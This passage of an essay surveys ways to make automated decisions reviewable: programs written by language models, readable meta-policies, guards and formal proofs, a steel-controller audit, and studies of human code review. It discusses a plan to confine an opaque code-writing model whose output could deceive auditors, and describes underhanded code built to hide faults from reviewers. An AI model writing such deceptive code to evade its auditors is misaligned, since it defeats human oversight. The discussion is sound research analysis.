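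On problems with 100 jobs and 20 machines, ProRL's schedules took 1.02 percent longer than the best known ones, compared with 7.06 percent for a neural network that switched between the same five rules and 3.90 percent for CP-SAT, a conventional solver, after an hour. ProRL did worse on small problems. With 15 jobs and 15 machines, its schedules took 9.14 percent longer than the best known ones, compared with 6.50 percent for the best neural scheduler and 0.02 percent for CP-SAT.

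Hu, Zhang and Baier limited the programs to a depth of four because people find large ones hard to follow, although their analysis suggests that deeper programs could perform better. They also trained a separate program for each problem, which took about 22 minutes on average. A factory that trained programs this way would need to review a new one for every schedule.

In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes control policies as programs. The method, MLES, keeps a pool of 16 programs. It repeatedly picks two, favoring the better ones, and gives GPT-4o-mini their code and pictures of how they behaved. The model looks for what went wrong and writes a new program, which joins the pool if it scores well enough.

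Hu, Tong and colleagues compared MLES with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on landing a simulated spacecraft and driving a simulated racing car. Both methods were allowed the same number of practice runs. On new tracks, the evolved driving programs averaged 96.4 out of 100, compared with 94.5 for the PPO networks. A version of MLES without the pictures scored 79.3. In the landing task, the programs scored 0.819 and the networks 0.846, where anything above 1 means that every landing succeeded. The 2,000 requests to the language model for the racing task cost about $0.42.

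The racing program received only the picture, the car's speed and its last action, and it located the road with ordinary image-processing code. But the picture was a small, simple image from a game. For more complex scenes, Hu, Tong and colleagues suggest using a neural network to interpret the camera image and pass its findings to readable code.

Twenty graduate students in computing also read the programs and reported that they could understand the code and that its comments helped. This is weak evidence that the programs can be reviewed, because people can think they understand a program and still overlook a fault in it.

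### Readable rules that choose among neural skills

Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, keep neural networks for the detailed work and put a short written rule in charge of them. They call the system NEXUS. One test used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers, shoots enemies and has to surface for oxygen. In words, the complete rule is:

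1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if there is a diver to collect, rescue the diver.
4. Otherwise, fight.

Surfacing, fighting and rescuing are separate skills, and a neural network carries out each one. GPT-4o drafted the rules from the game's manual and wrote a reward for training each skill. Emunds and colleagues then corrected the drafts, changing distances, priorities and rewards. An older system needed 16 readable rules with 46 conditions to control every movement of the submarine. NEXUS needs four rules with four conditions because its rules do not cover steering or aiming.

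Emunds and colleagues trained a standard network on the game's points, and it learned to score mainly by shooting enemies. It collected an average of 4.8 divers per game, while NEXUS collected 12.4. When the researchers removed the enemies, which makes the game easier for a person, the network collected 4.0 divers and NEXUS collected 41.0. The written rule restored the purpose described in the manual.

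NEXUS did not perform best in every comparison. BlendRL, an earlier hybrid with more hand-written logic, collected 15.8 divers in the normal game and 55.6 without enemies, though its results varied widely. In Kangaroo, another Atari game, NEXUS got 83.8 percent of the way through a level, but only 52.0 percent after Emunds and colleagues removed the threats.

The written rule explains why the submarine surfaced, but not how it steers or what it does on the way up. A car built this way could have the rule "if there is a stop sign ahead, use the stopping skill", while the skill had learned to roll over the stop line. Reviewers could read the reward for stopping, but they would have to test the network to find out what it learned.

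NEXUS also relies on the positions of the submarine, divers and enemies, which Emunds and colleagues gave it directly instead of having it find them on the screen. To imitate an unreliable detector, they replaced about 10 percent of the object readings with those from the previous moment and added random errors to all of them. When they introduced these errors only during testing, every method they compared did significantly worse at Seaquest. Training with the same errors made NEXUS much more robust.

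### Objections to the proposal

Recognising things in ordinary photographs remains the hardest task for plain code. Segerie and Gédéon call this the crux, since nobody knows whether a system can match large networks without being a large network itself. They argue that human programmers are slow and expensive, so past failures do not show what a language model could write with far more effort. They also cite a study that extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a neural network program, and taught them to grandmasters, so some of what a network has learned can evidently be put in a form that people can use.

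The newer experiments give this reply some support. With GPT-5-mini, MLES needed 346 requests to match the racing score that GPT-4o-mini had reached after 2,000. But the newer model scored slightly lower in the landing task, so a stronger model does not always find a better program. None of these experiments used plain code to recognise objects in ordinary photographs. The flower prototype came closest to trying this, but its parts were networks.

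The code might also grow too large to review. Segerie and Gédéon point to the constant length of Stockfish's code and suggest that language models could regularly tidy the program. Their rough upper estimate of its size is 100 million lines, which they say is the size of Apple's macOS. This assumes ten lines for each of the 10 million or so concepts a person would know after learning one every minute for 20 years. A program of that size seems possible to write, but one person reading 1,000 lines a day would need more than 270 years to read it.

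Segerie and Gédéon would therefore leave much of the checking to language models and automatic tests. They cite SQLite, a widely used database program, which they say has 590 lines of tests for every line of code. Such tests can show that a program does what its developers intended, but not whether they should have intended it. Reviewers who approve one small change at a time can also miss the combined effect of several changes. One pull request might reward applicants for unbroken employment and another for full-time work. Each could seem reasonable to its reviewer, yet together they would count twice against parents who had taken time out.

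A third difficulty is that the language model writing the code is opaque. Segerie and Gédéon would confine it to a laboratory, treat everything it writes as untrusted and release only code that has passed an audit. They assume they can neglect what they call deep deception, which they consider overestimated. The plan depends heavily on this assumption if reviewers cannot reliably spot code written to deceive them, a question covered in the section on human review.

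A model can cause trouble without being deceptive, because it may bring habits from its own training into the rules it writes, as the résumé tests suggest. In the founder experiment, a statistical filter checked GPT-5.2's ideas against the data, but it would have passed any prejudice that was also in the data. Such a habit would at least have to appear in the code, as a condition or a weight that someone could question.

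For the most powerful systems, the plan also depends on developers keeping their strongest opaque models inside their laboratories and releasing only readable programs, under an agreement between several countries. Segerie and Gédéon admit that this seems very unstable and that the world is not heading in that direction, but they reply that coordination would be necessary even without their plan. That may be true, but developers following the plan would give up performance that a rival could offer. Stockfish's developers, who were not bound by any such agreement, dropped their readable evaluation.

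An organisation with a narrow task, such as a university or an employer, can choose to use a short program and accept some loss of accuracy without waiting for an agreement. Segerie and Gédéon rank possible uses of their method by ambition, and one of the more modest is a transparent program that filters CVs without using protected characteristics.

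## Checking automated decisions against written specifications

An organisation that keeps an opaque model because a readable program would be less accurate can still write down what the model must not do. A statement such as "the car comes to a complete stop at every stop sign" is a specification if it is precise enough to test or prove. A specification can be far shorter than the system it applies to because it only rules out a few actions.

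Engineers can use a specification in three ways. They can build a guard, a small program that checks each action during use and blocks forbidden ones. They can test the system on a sample of inputs and look for violations. Or they can look for a proof, a logical argument that the system meets the specification for every input in a stated range.

Suppose a flaw affects one input in 1,000. Someone who tests 200 random inputs has an 82 percent chance of missing it. No sound proof of correctness can cover the affected inputs, so a failed attempt at one may reveal the flaw. A guard blocks the resulting action but doesn't fix the flaw.

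### A guard for a stop sign

A guard for a car whose network has learned to roll through stop signs could look like this:

```
repeat many times a second:
    v = speed the network asks for, in metres per second
    if a stop sign applies and the car has not yet stopped for it:
        d = distance to the line, in metres
        v = the smaller of v and √(2 × 3 × d)
    send v to the car
```

The square root gives the highest speed from which a car can stop within d metres if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared. That is about 39 km/h at 20 metres from the line, 9 km/h at 1 metre and zero at the line. If the network outputs a lower speed, the guard doesn't change it. Once the car has stopped, the network controls when it moves off.

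Like an extracted program, the guard relies on other software to detect the sign and measure the distance. It also works only if the brakes can deliver the deceleration. On ice, the car could slide over the line even if the guard's code had no mistakes.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues automatically generate guards they call shields. Engineers supply a specification and a simplified model of how the surroundings respond to each action. A program treats the task as a game in which the surroundings can respond in any way the model allows. It finds every state from which those responses could cause a violation whatever the system does, and the shield blocks any action that might lead to such a state.

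One example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. In temporal logic, a notation for rules about time, the overflow rule is G(level < 100), where G means "always". The resulting shield prevents the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve could let in 6 litres before it was allowed to close, which would raise a level of 94 litres to 100.

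A shield can give the network a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the network has chosen it. In the second arrangement, the network may still choose unsafe actions after training, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield running permanently. This lets engineers change the rule without changing the network. *Follow the STARs* (2025) notes that developers who build a specification into training instead have to repeat the work whenever the specification changes.

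### Auditing 174 steel-rolling controllers

In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) combined tests and proofs in a study of hot steel rolling. A mill passes a hot slab between rollers several times to make it thinner. Before each pass, a controller chooses how many millimetres to take off, how long to wait and how fast to roll. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, wrote controllers in Python and revised them using results from a physics simulator. The best one scored 55.5 on the eight jobs used during this search, compared with 41.0 for a simple controller the researchers wrote by hand.

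Siboni and colleagues then audited 174 of the generated controllers in five layers:

1. **Code checks.** The audit tool reads the code without running it and looks for problems such as missing return values, forbidden file access and possible division by zero.
2. **Range analysis.** It works out the lowest and highest value each quantity can take. If the slab is 5 to 110 mm thick and the target is 5 to 15 mm, the amount left to remove lies between −10 and 105 mm.
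3. **Specifications.** Eleven requirements describe acceptable rolling, for example that a higher force on the rollers should lead to a lower speed.
4. **Proof.** The tool translates the code into logical formulas, and a program called Z3 tries to prove that the requirements hold for all inputs in the stated ranges.
5. **Tests.** The tool runs each controller on 200 random inputs and seven hand-picked edge cases, to check requirements that Z3 could not handle and to catch crashes.

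The whole audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller. Its most important requirement is that the mill must never make the slab too thin, because nobody can put the steel back. Let h be the current thickness, g the target and r the reduction the controller asks for. The requirement is

r ≤ h − g, for every input in the stated ranges

Z3 looks for an input that breaks the rule by making r greater than h − g. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the rule.

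| Requirement | Proved | Disproved | Left to tests | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overshoot the target | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thicker slab, larger reduction | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |
| Smaller grains in the steel, longer wait | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Higher force, lower speed | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
| Speed responds to force or temperature | 0 | 0 | 174 | 92 |

The perfect result in the top row is due in large part to the simulator. Before each pass, the simulator gives the controller a list of permitted reductions, none larger than h − g, and enforces it. Z3 completes the proof by showing that every reduction on the list satisfies the requirement. A controller that chose poorly could therefore also pass, as long as it kept to the list.

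The requirements also cover only the controller's commands, not what then happens in the mill. Over 81 simulated jobs, the best controller exceeded the force or torque limits 13 times and the hand-written one four times. To rule out such violations, the audit would need a model of how steel responds to the rollers.

### How the best controller stalled

Siboni and colleagues next tried the controllers on 42 jobs outside the conditions used in the search. The best controller never finished five of them. In the part of its code that matters here, it chooses the reduction as follows:

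1. If the amount left to remove is no more than the largest permitted reduction, remove all of it.
2. Otherwise, choose a reduction based on the size of the grains in the steel. The smallest option takes off about 9.5 percent of the current thickness.

One of the five jobs was to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. After several passes the slab was 5.400015 mm thick, which left 3.400015 mm to remove. Permitted reductions come in steps of 0.1 mm, so the largest was 3.4 mm. The first condition failed by 0.000015 mm, and the controller moved on to the second line, which gave 9.5 percent of 5.4 mm, or about 0.5 mm. But the simulator treats any reduction below 1 mm as zero. The slab's thickness didn't change, so the controller repeated the same choice until the job reached its limit of 25 passes.

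The controller never broke the overshoot rule, since 0.5 mm is less than 3.4 mm. A controller that did nothing at all would satisfy that rule too. Siboni and colleagues give the requirement that was missing. If m is the largest permitted reduction, it is

if h − g ≥ 1 and m ≥ 1, then r ≥ 1

If at least 1 mm remains and the mill may remove 1 mm, the controller must remove at least 1 mm. The stalled controller breaks this rule because it commands a removal of 0.5 mm.

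The proofs covered targets from 5 mm up, so a target of 2 mm was outside their range. Extending the range would not have helped, because the same flaw occurs within the original range. With a target of 5 mm, the controller outputs a reduction of 2.0 mm when the slab is 7.00 mm thick but only 0.7 mm when it is 7.05 mm. The proof was valid for both inputs, but it proved a different requirement.

Siboni and colleagues also reduced the problem by simulating each job in advance with four controllers and keeping the best result. A group of four that included the stalling controller failed on one of the 42 jobs, and a group from another set of searches finished them all. Engineers could use this method without first identifying the requirement they had forgotten, but they would need an accurate simulator.

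### Faults in the audit tool

Running the audit on all 174 controllers exposed five faults in the audit tool. In two of them, the tests gave controllers incorrect lists of permitted actions, which made 22 controllers appear to break rules they had obeyed. Two others caused crashes, one in the range analysis and one when the tests reached the hand-written controller.

The fifth fault produced false proofs. When the tool could not translate a line of code into logic, it sometimes kept the old value of a variable that the line should have changed. In the best controller, it missed the line that set the reduction and kept an earlier value of zero. It then "proved" that the controller never outputs a smaller reduction for a thicker slab. This is true of a controller that always outputs zero, but the real one breaks the rule at 7.00 and 7.05 mm. The tool had given 63 controllers a proof of this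 kind.

After the repair, the tool did not prove that requirement for any controller and relied on the tests instead. The tests found violations in 13 controllers but not in the best one, which violates the requirement only in narrow bands of thickness.

Siboni and colleagues also found that they had encoded one requirement wrongly. The tool compared a fixed formula with itself instead of examining the controller, so it "proved" the requirement for all 174 controllers. With the encoding corrected, it proved the requirement for 98. A false proof is more dangerous than a false alarm because a false alarm wastes an engineer's time, while a false proof gives people a reason to stop looking for errors.

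### Proofs about neural networks

Guards and tests work much the same way for a neural network as for a Python program, because they need only the inputs and outputs. Proofs are much harder for a neural network. Siboni and colleagues' proof method follows a program's "if" statements, and they say their audit does not apply to neural controllers.

In a common type of network, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. Each neuron is either off or on, so a network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of off and on. With 50 neurons, that is more than 10¹⁵, so a tool that examined every combination separately would take too long to be practical on a large network.

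Tools can save work by tracking ranges through the network, as the second layer of the steel audit did for code, but the ranges may be too wide to prove anything. Suppose two neurons both output the same number x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but a method that uses only the two ranges gives a range of −1 to 1. If the specification requires an answer below 0.5, the method cannot prove that the network meets it, even though the network always does. Splitting the input range into smaller pieces gives tighter results but takes more computing.

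The specification can also be hard to write. Nobody has a formula that defines, in terms of pixels, which pictures contain a stop sign. Engineers may still be able to write a requirement for the whole car, such as keeping a minimum distance from other vehicles, and treat the image network as a component that sometimes makes mistakes.

Current plans for this research suggest that its reach is still limited. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, sets out the May 2026 plan for a programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. It warns that a direct proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable may not be tractable. The alternative it favours is a neural certificate, a second learned function whose existence guarantees the property. For stability, this could be a function V that acts like a measure of energy and satisfies

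V(next state) < V(current state)

everywhere except at the desired state. If V keeps falling towards its lowest value in this way, the system settles down. Finding a suitable V is hard, but training can do that part, and checking the finished function is much cheaper. The check still depends on a correct model of how the grid moves from one state to the next.

Engineers can also combine methods. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses verification of a network to guide a shield around it. Another option is to extract a readable program and verify that instead, as Bastani and colleagues did with their simplified Pong tree.

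### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to much more powerful systems. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification within that world model, or at least puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The steel audit had a specification and a verifier, but its proofs used no model of the steel.

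Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. If a self-driving car completes a million miles safely, that is some evidence that the next million will be safe, but other drivers may drive more aggressively once they are used to such cars.

They grade each part by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers, for example, range from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a sound guarantee with a proof short enough for people to check. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and strong guarantees need level 8 or above. By this standard, the steel study's random tests would rank well below level 8. Its proofs would rank near the top, but only for the narrow requirements they covered.

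The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for a system that provably meets its specification in the model for n steps. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, the system will meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 10,000, this comes to 90 percent over 1,000 steps but 37 percent over 10,000. A system that makes ten decisions a second reaches 10,000 in under 17 minutes.

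People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of things a person might do and proving that the system is safe for all of them, without predicting which will happen. A car could then allow for a pedestrian either waiting or stepping out. The proof omits real behaviour if the set is too narrow, and the car may have to crawl past every pavement if it is too wide.

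Developers could instead learn the world model from data. However, *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that such a model is safe to use. Errors can also enter through the model's observations, memory or later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for learned models that computers can analyse formally, and presents this as a vision supported by early results.

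Critics doubt that adequate world models are possible for the most serious risks. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that modelling the biology needed for some of these proofs would take about a thousand years of progress. He supports using AI to write verified software, but thinks this would not be a competitive replacement for generally capable AI or a substitute for other safety work.

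Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. The point about assumptions is fair, since testers assume that future inputs will resemble their samples. But that point does not show that anyone can build a good enough model of human biology before it is needed. The proposal is more convincing for narrow tasks, such as proving that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, where engineers need to model very little of the outside world.

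ARIA's programme has moved towards tasks of this kind. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate advanced AI working under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why it had dropped its plan to fund specialised AI for the work. General models were improving so quickly that he expected them to develop many of the necessary abilities without that funding.

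The 2026 plan moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and proof. It also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will start with cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. This choice has good precedent. In an earlier American defence project, verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann adds that as computers take over more of the proving, people will need to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions.

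### Speed limits, acceptance rates and single cases

Speeding is one of the easiest undesirable patterns to specify. If v is the car's speed and L is the road's speed limit, the rule is v ≤ L at every moment. A guard can enforce this by capping the network's speed command at L. The remaining difficulties are practical, such as knowing when a school zone is active.

A gap in acceptance rates can also be written in symbols. A university could require that

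| P(accepted | group A) − P(accepted | group B) | ≤ 0.05

The admissions panel described earlier, with its 30-point gap, clearly broke this rule. But the rule applies to a whole set of decisions, so no single acceptance or refusal violates it. A guard that enforced it one applicant at a time might have to refuse someone because of decisions about earlier applicants.

A proof would also need a world model, because acceptance rates depend on who applies. Tests are a better fit, provided they use enough cases. Suppose a system accepts exactly half of each group in the long run. In a test with 100 applicants from each group, the measured gap in acceptance rates will still exceed 5 percentage points about 44 percent of the time by chance.

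Another possible rule is that two applicants who differ only in their group must receive the same score. This requirement is well suited to proof when the scoring rule is readable. Siboni and colleagues' tool already compares two copies of a controller that differ in only one input, and an auditor could compare two applicants in the same way. However, the admissions model that used only club membership would pass because it never receives the applicant's group, even though it gave most of the places to group A. A later section discusses which of these rules an institution should adopt.

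Unfair treatment in a single case is much harder to specify. Suppose an employer's software has passed the tests on acceptance rates and matched pairs, but it rejects a woman who took two years off work to care for a parent. Whether the rejection was unfair depends on how well she could do the job, how strong the other applicants were and whether the break affected her skills. The software may have no record of these things, and reasonable people could disagree even if it did.

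Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same difficulty with "harm", which has borderline cases that no definition settles. They mention that such a term could be defined by how a group of wise people would judge the outcome. For hiring, someone would have to model those judgements, and a model trained on past judgements could bring back the habits the specification was meant to exclude.

An employer could instead use a measurable proxy, such as a requirement that the software give a job-related reason for every refusal. But if developers optimise the software to meet that requirement, it might find an acceptable reason for any refusal. The employer can also specify a procedure, such as having a person reconsider every refusal that an applicant disputes. A computer can check that the review took place, but not that it was fair.

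## How well people review rules and code

People can read specifications, extracted programs and code written by language models, and anyone who relies on these assumes that a competent reader will notice a bad line. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption, first with short formulas and more recently with software, where language models now write code faster than people can read it.

### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

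*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 laypeople, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model. For each apartment they saw eight facts, including the floor area and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms.

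Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied. In the first three experiments, some people had a model that used all eight facts and others had one that used two. Some could see the model's formula, while others saw only its answers. The short formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet + a fixed amount

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. A separate group did the task without a model.

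The last apartment, which was invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula greatly overvalued it because it added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, almost as much as it added for the entire floor area.

People who saw the short formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they had understood it. On ordinary apartments, though, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people with the opaque eight-fact model followed theirs, even though most would have done better by copying the model's answers. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not.

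| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Correcting the model's large mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse with a visible formula |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Worse with a visible formula |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Worse with a visible formula, but only without the warning |

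Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the odd combination of rooms because the formula gave them too many numbers to look at. Guessing the model's answer first may also have pulled people's own estimates towards it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step. The warning, a line of red text about the bedrooms and bathrooms, removed the gap.

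These results are discouraging for anyone hoping that people will catch a rule's mistakes because they can see the rule, but they are less informative about people whose job is to examine it. The 2021 version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* explains that correcting a mistake meant giving a better price, whether or not the participant understood why the model was wrong. Nobody asked participants to look for a flaw in the formula. The researchers looked for one when designing the test and found it by reading the $350,000 next to "bathrooms". They say this would have been harder with an opaque model.

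The experiments also used only one kind of model, a few unusual apartments, and participants who earned at most $2.50. Specialists reading a rule list about bail or hiring might do better or worse.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who could see how a model worked had an average error of 108.75, against 115.90 for people who could not. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study did not show that seeing how the model worked helped or harmed accuracy. Freedom to adjust the predictions had a clearer effect. People who could use the predictions as they liked had an average error of 100.0, against 128.3 for people who could not change them.

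The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept a model's recommendations, including the wrong ones. It also describes a study of 100 people in which longer explanations slowed participants down and left them less satisfied.

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) uses a task closer to rule review. Participants predict bicycle rentals with a model that makes systematic errors, then choose from six options the range of values where they think the model is badly wrong. Someone who approves a hiring rule needs this skill more than the ability to correct one price.

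### Twice the output and less human review

A formula with two terms takes seconds to read. Programmers who review each other's code have much more to read, and the amount is growing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, using AI tools. The company reached that goal in the tenth month.

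| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Nobody assigned the tools at random, so AI may not account for the whole increase. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that using the tools multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. They regard the company as close to a best case because it paid for unlimited use.

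The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 later. The number that received a written comment from a human reviewer rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number that did not quadrupled, from about 61 to about 245.

Reviewers gave AI-written code some scrutiny. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written attracted about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merging. But the median reviewer still wrote comments in only about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

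The code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both results are reassuring about crashes and other faults that people notice quickly. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The measures would also miss most undesirable patterns. For example, a hiring program that marks down applicants for career breaks runs without an error message, so developers are unlikely to reverse the change that added the penalty.

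*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. A few prolific contributors may therefore account for much of the gap.

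### A million new lines in 11 days

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. In May 2026 he had it translated from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this in 11 days with up to 64 copies of Claude, Anthropic's language model, working at once. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he is an interested party.

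The old program had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,339 hours to read it. The change that Sumner had to approve added 1,009,272 lines, which would take 2,523 hours at the same speed, or 63 weeks of 40 hours.

The rate of 400 lines an hour is an assumption, and careful reading of unfamiliar code could well be slower. At 200 lines an hour, the new code would take 5,046 hours to read. At 2,000 lines an hour, which allows less than two seconds a line, it would still take 505 hours, and 11 days contain only 264. At any plausible reading speed, Sumner could not have read all the new code before he merged it.

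Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. One copy of Claude then translated each file, and two others reviewed the result. The reviewers saw the new code without the translator's reasoning and had instructions to assume it was wrong. Sumner checked that they were catching real discrepancies and read a lot of the code himself, side by side with the original. When he saw a recurring fault, such as Claude substituting empty stand-ins for functions that would not compile, he changed the instructions instead of correcting each case by hand.

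Bun also had an unusually large set of tests, which did not depend on the language Bun was written in. On one operating system, they made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed, with none skipped or deleted.

The new version fixed 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the old one. It also introduced 19 known regressions, or failures in things that had worked before, and the team has since fixed them all. Anthropic has used the new version in Claude Code, its programming tool, since June. Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found evidence that supports this.

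Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line ran a step inside a check that its result was right. Zig ran the check in every version of the program. Rust leaves its near-identical check out of the version that users receive, so the step was left out too. The developers' test version still worked, so a reviewer comparing the two lines had little reason to suspect a problem.

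The translation also copied at least one mistake from the old code, an off-by-one index. The mistake had caused no trouble until a placeholder in the new code lowered a limit on the number of file names, which made it possible to trigger the error. A faithful translation keeps old faults, and tests that define "correct" as "the same as before" will not detect them. This standard was reasonable for Bun, since its users wanted the same program with fewer crashes. But an employer who had a language model translate an old screening program this way could get cleaner, more modern code that keeps any bad habits the old program had.

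### Code written to look harmless

Unlike Bun's regressions, some bugs are written to deceive the reader. In the Underhanded C Contest, entrants write a C program that looks clear and innocent but secretly does something wrong, such as miscounting votes or skimming money from transactions. Scott Craver of Binghamton University ran the contest to raise awareness, according to *International contest asks hackers to write 'evil' code* (2015).

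Entries in the Underhanded C Contest scored more if the hidden fault, once found, could pass for a beginner's mistake. One year, the task was to write software that misdirects airport luggage. A runner-up needed only 71 lines, which the organisers called extremely readable.

Such code works because people don't read every line as a computer would execute it. They use names, comments and layout to work out what a passage is for, then check that it seems to do that. The computer follows the exact rules of the language, whatever the names suggest. A fault can also come from two distant lines that are each harmless alone, or appear only with an unusual input that the reader doesn't think of.

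The same thing can happen in a decision rule without any trickery. Suppose a screening program contains the line "if experience is less than 3 years, reject". A reviewer who thinks this reasonable may not look up how the program calculates "experience", even if that code is just as readable. If another file defines it as the time since the applicant's last gap in employment, the program will reject a woman who worked for nine years, took two years off to care for a parent and has been back for one year, because it counts only the last year.

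The contest doesn't measure how often reviewers miss hidden faults, because skilled people designed the entries to be missed and the organisers picked the best. But it shows that short, readable code can still hide deliberate faults. This is a serious problem for Segerie and Gédéon's plan to rely on audits, because readable code would not be enough to stop a model that was trying to deceive its auditors.

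### What would make review work better

Smaller changes are easier to follow, but splitting up a large change doesn't reduce the total reading time. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer could read the company's median pull request of 61 lines in about nine minutes. Bun's new code would make about 16,500 pull requests of that size, which would still take 2,523 hours to read. Organisations that want people to read all the code that makes their decisions have to limit the amount of code, as developers do when they keep a model to a few lines.

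Tests can catch faults that a reader would miss, because their results depend on what the code does rather than how it looks. In the screening example, an employer could submit two applications with ten years of work each, one with a two-year gap and one without. If the program accepts one and rejects the other, the test reveals how the program defines "experience", even if that definition looks harmless in the code. As with checks of fidelity, someone must first think to test for career breaks.

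Based on the apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose that reviewers could decide a few cases themselves before they see the rule, and that software could point out unusual cases. They also propose hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them. Hiding the workings suits someone pricing an apartment better than someone approving the formula, who has to read it.

Developers already use language models to help review code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Between 39 and 46 percent used it to draft comments that a person then checked, and 13 to 23 percent let it comment on its own. A quarter used it to decide which changes deserved the most attention, which could help a team with limited time focus on the lines that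 affect people.

These figures measure how much developers use AI reviewers, not how many faults the reviewers find. Sumner gives examples of serious bugs that Claude's reviewers caught before merging, including one that would have freed the same memory twice, but he gives no detection rate. The 19 regressions got past both the reviewers and the tests. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers. To test a reviewer, a company could plant known faults in its code, including some that treat applicants unfairly, and count how many the reviewer finds and how many false alarms it raises.

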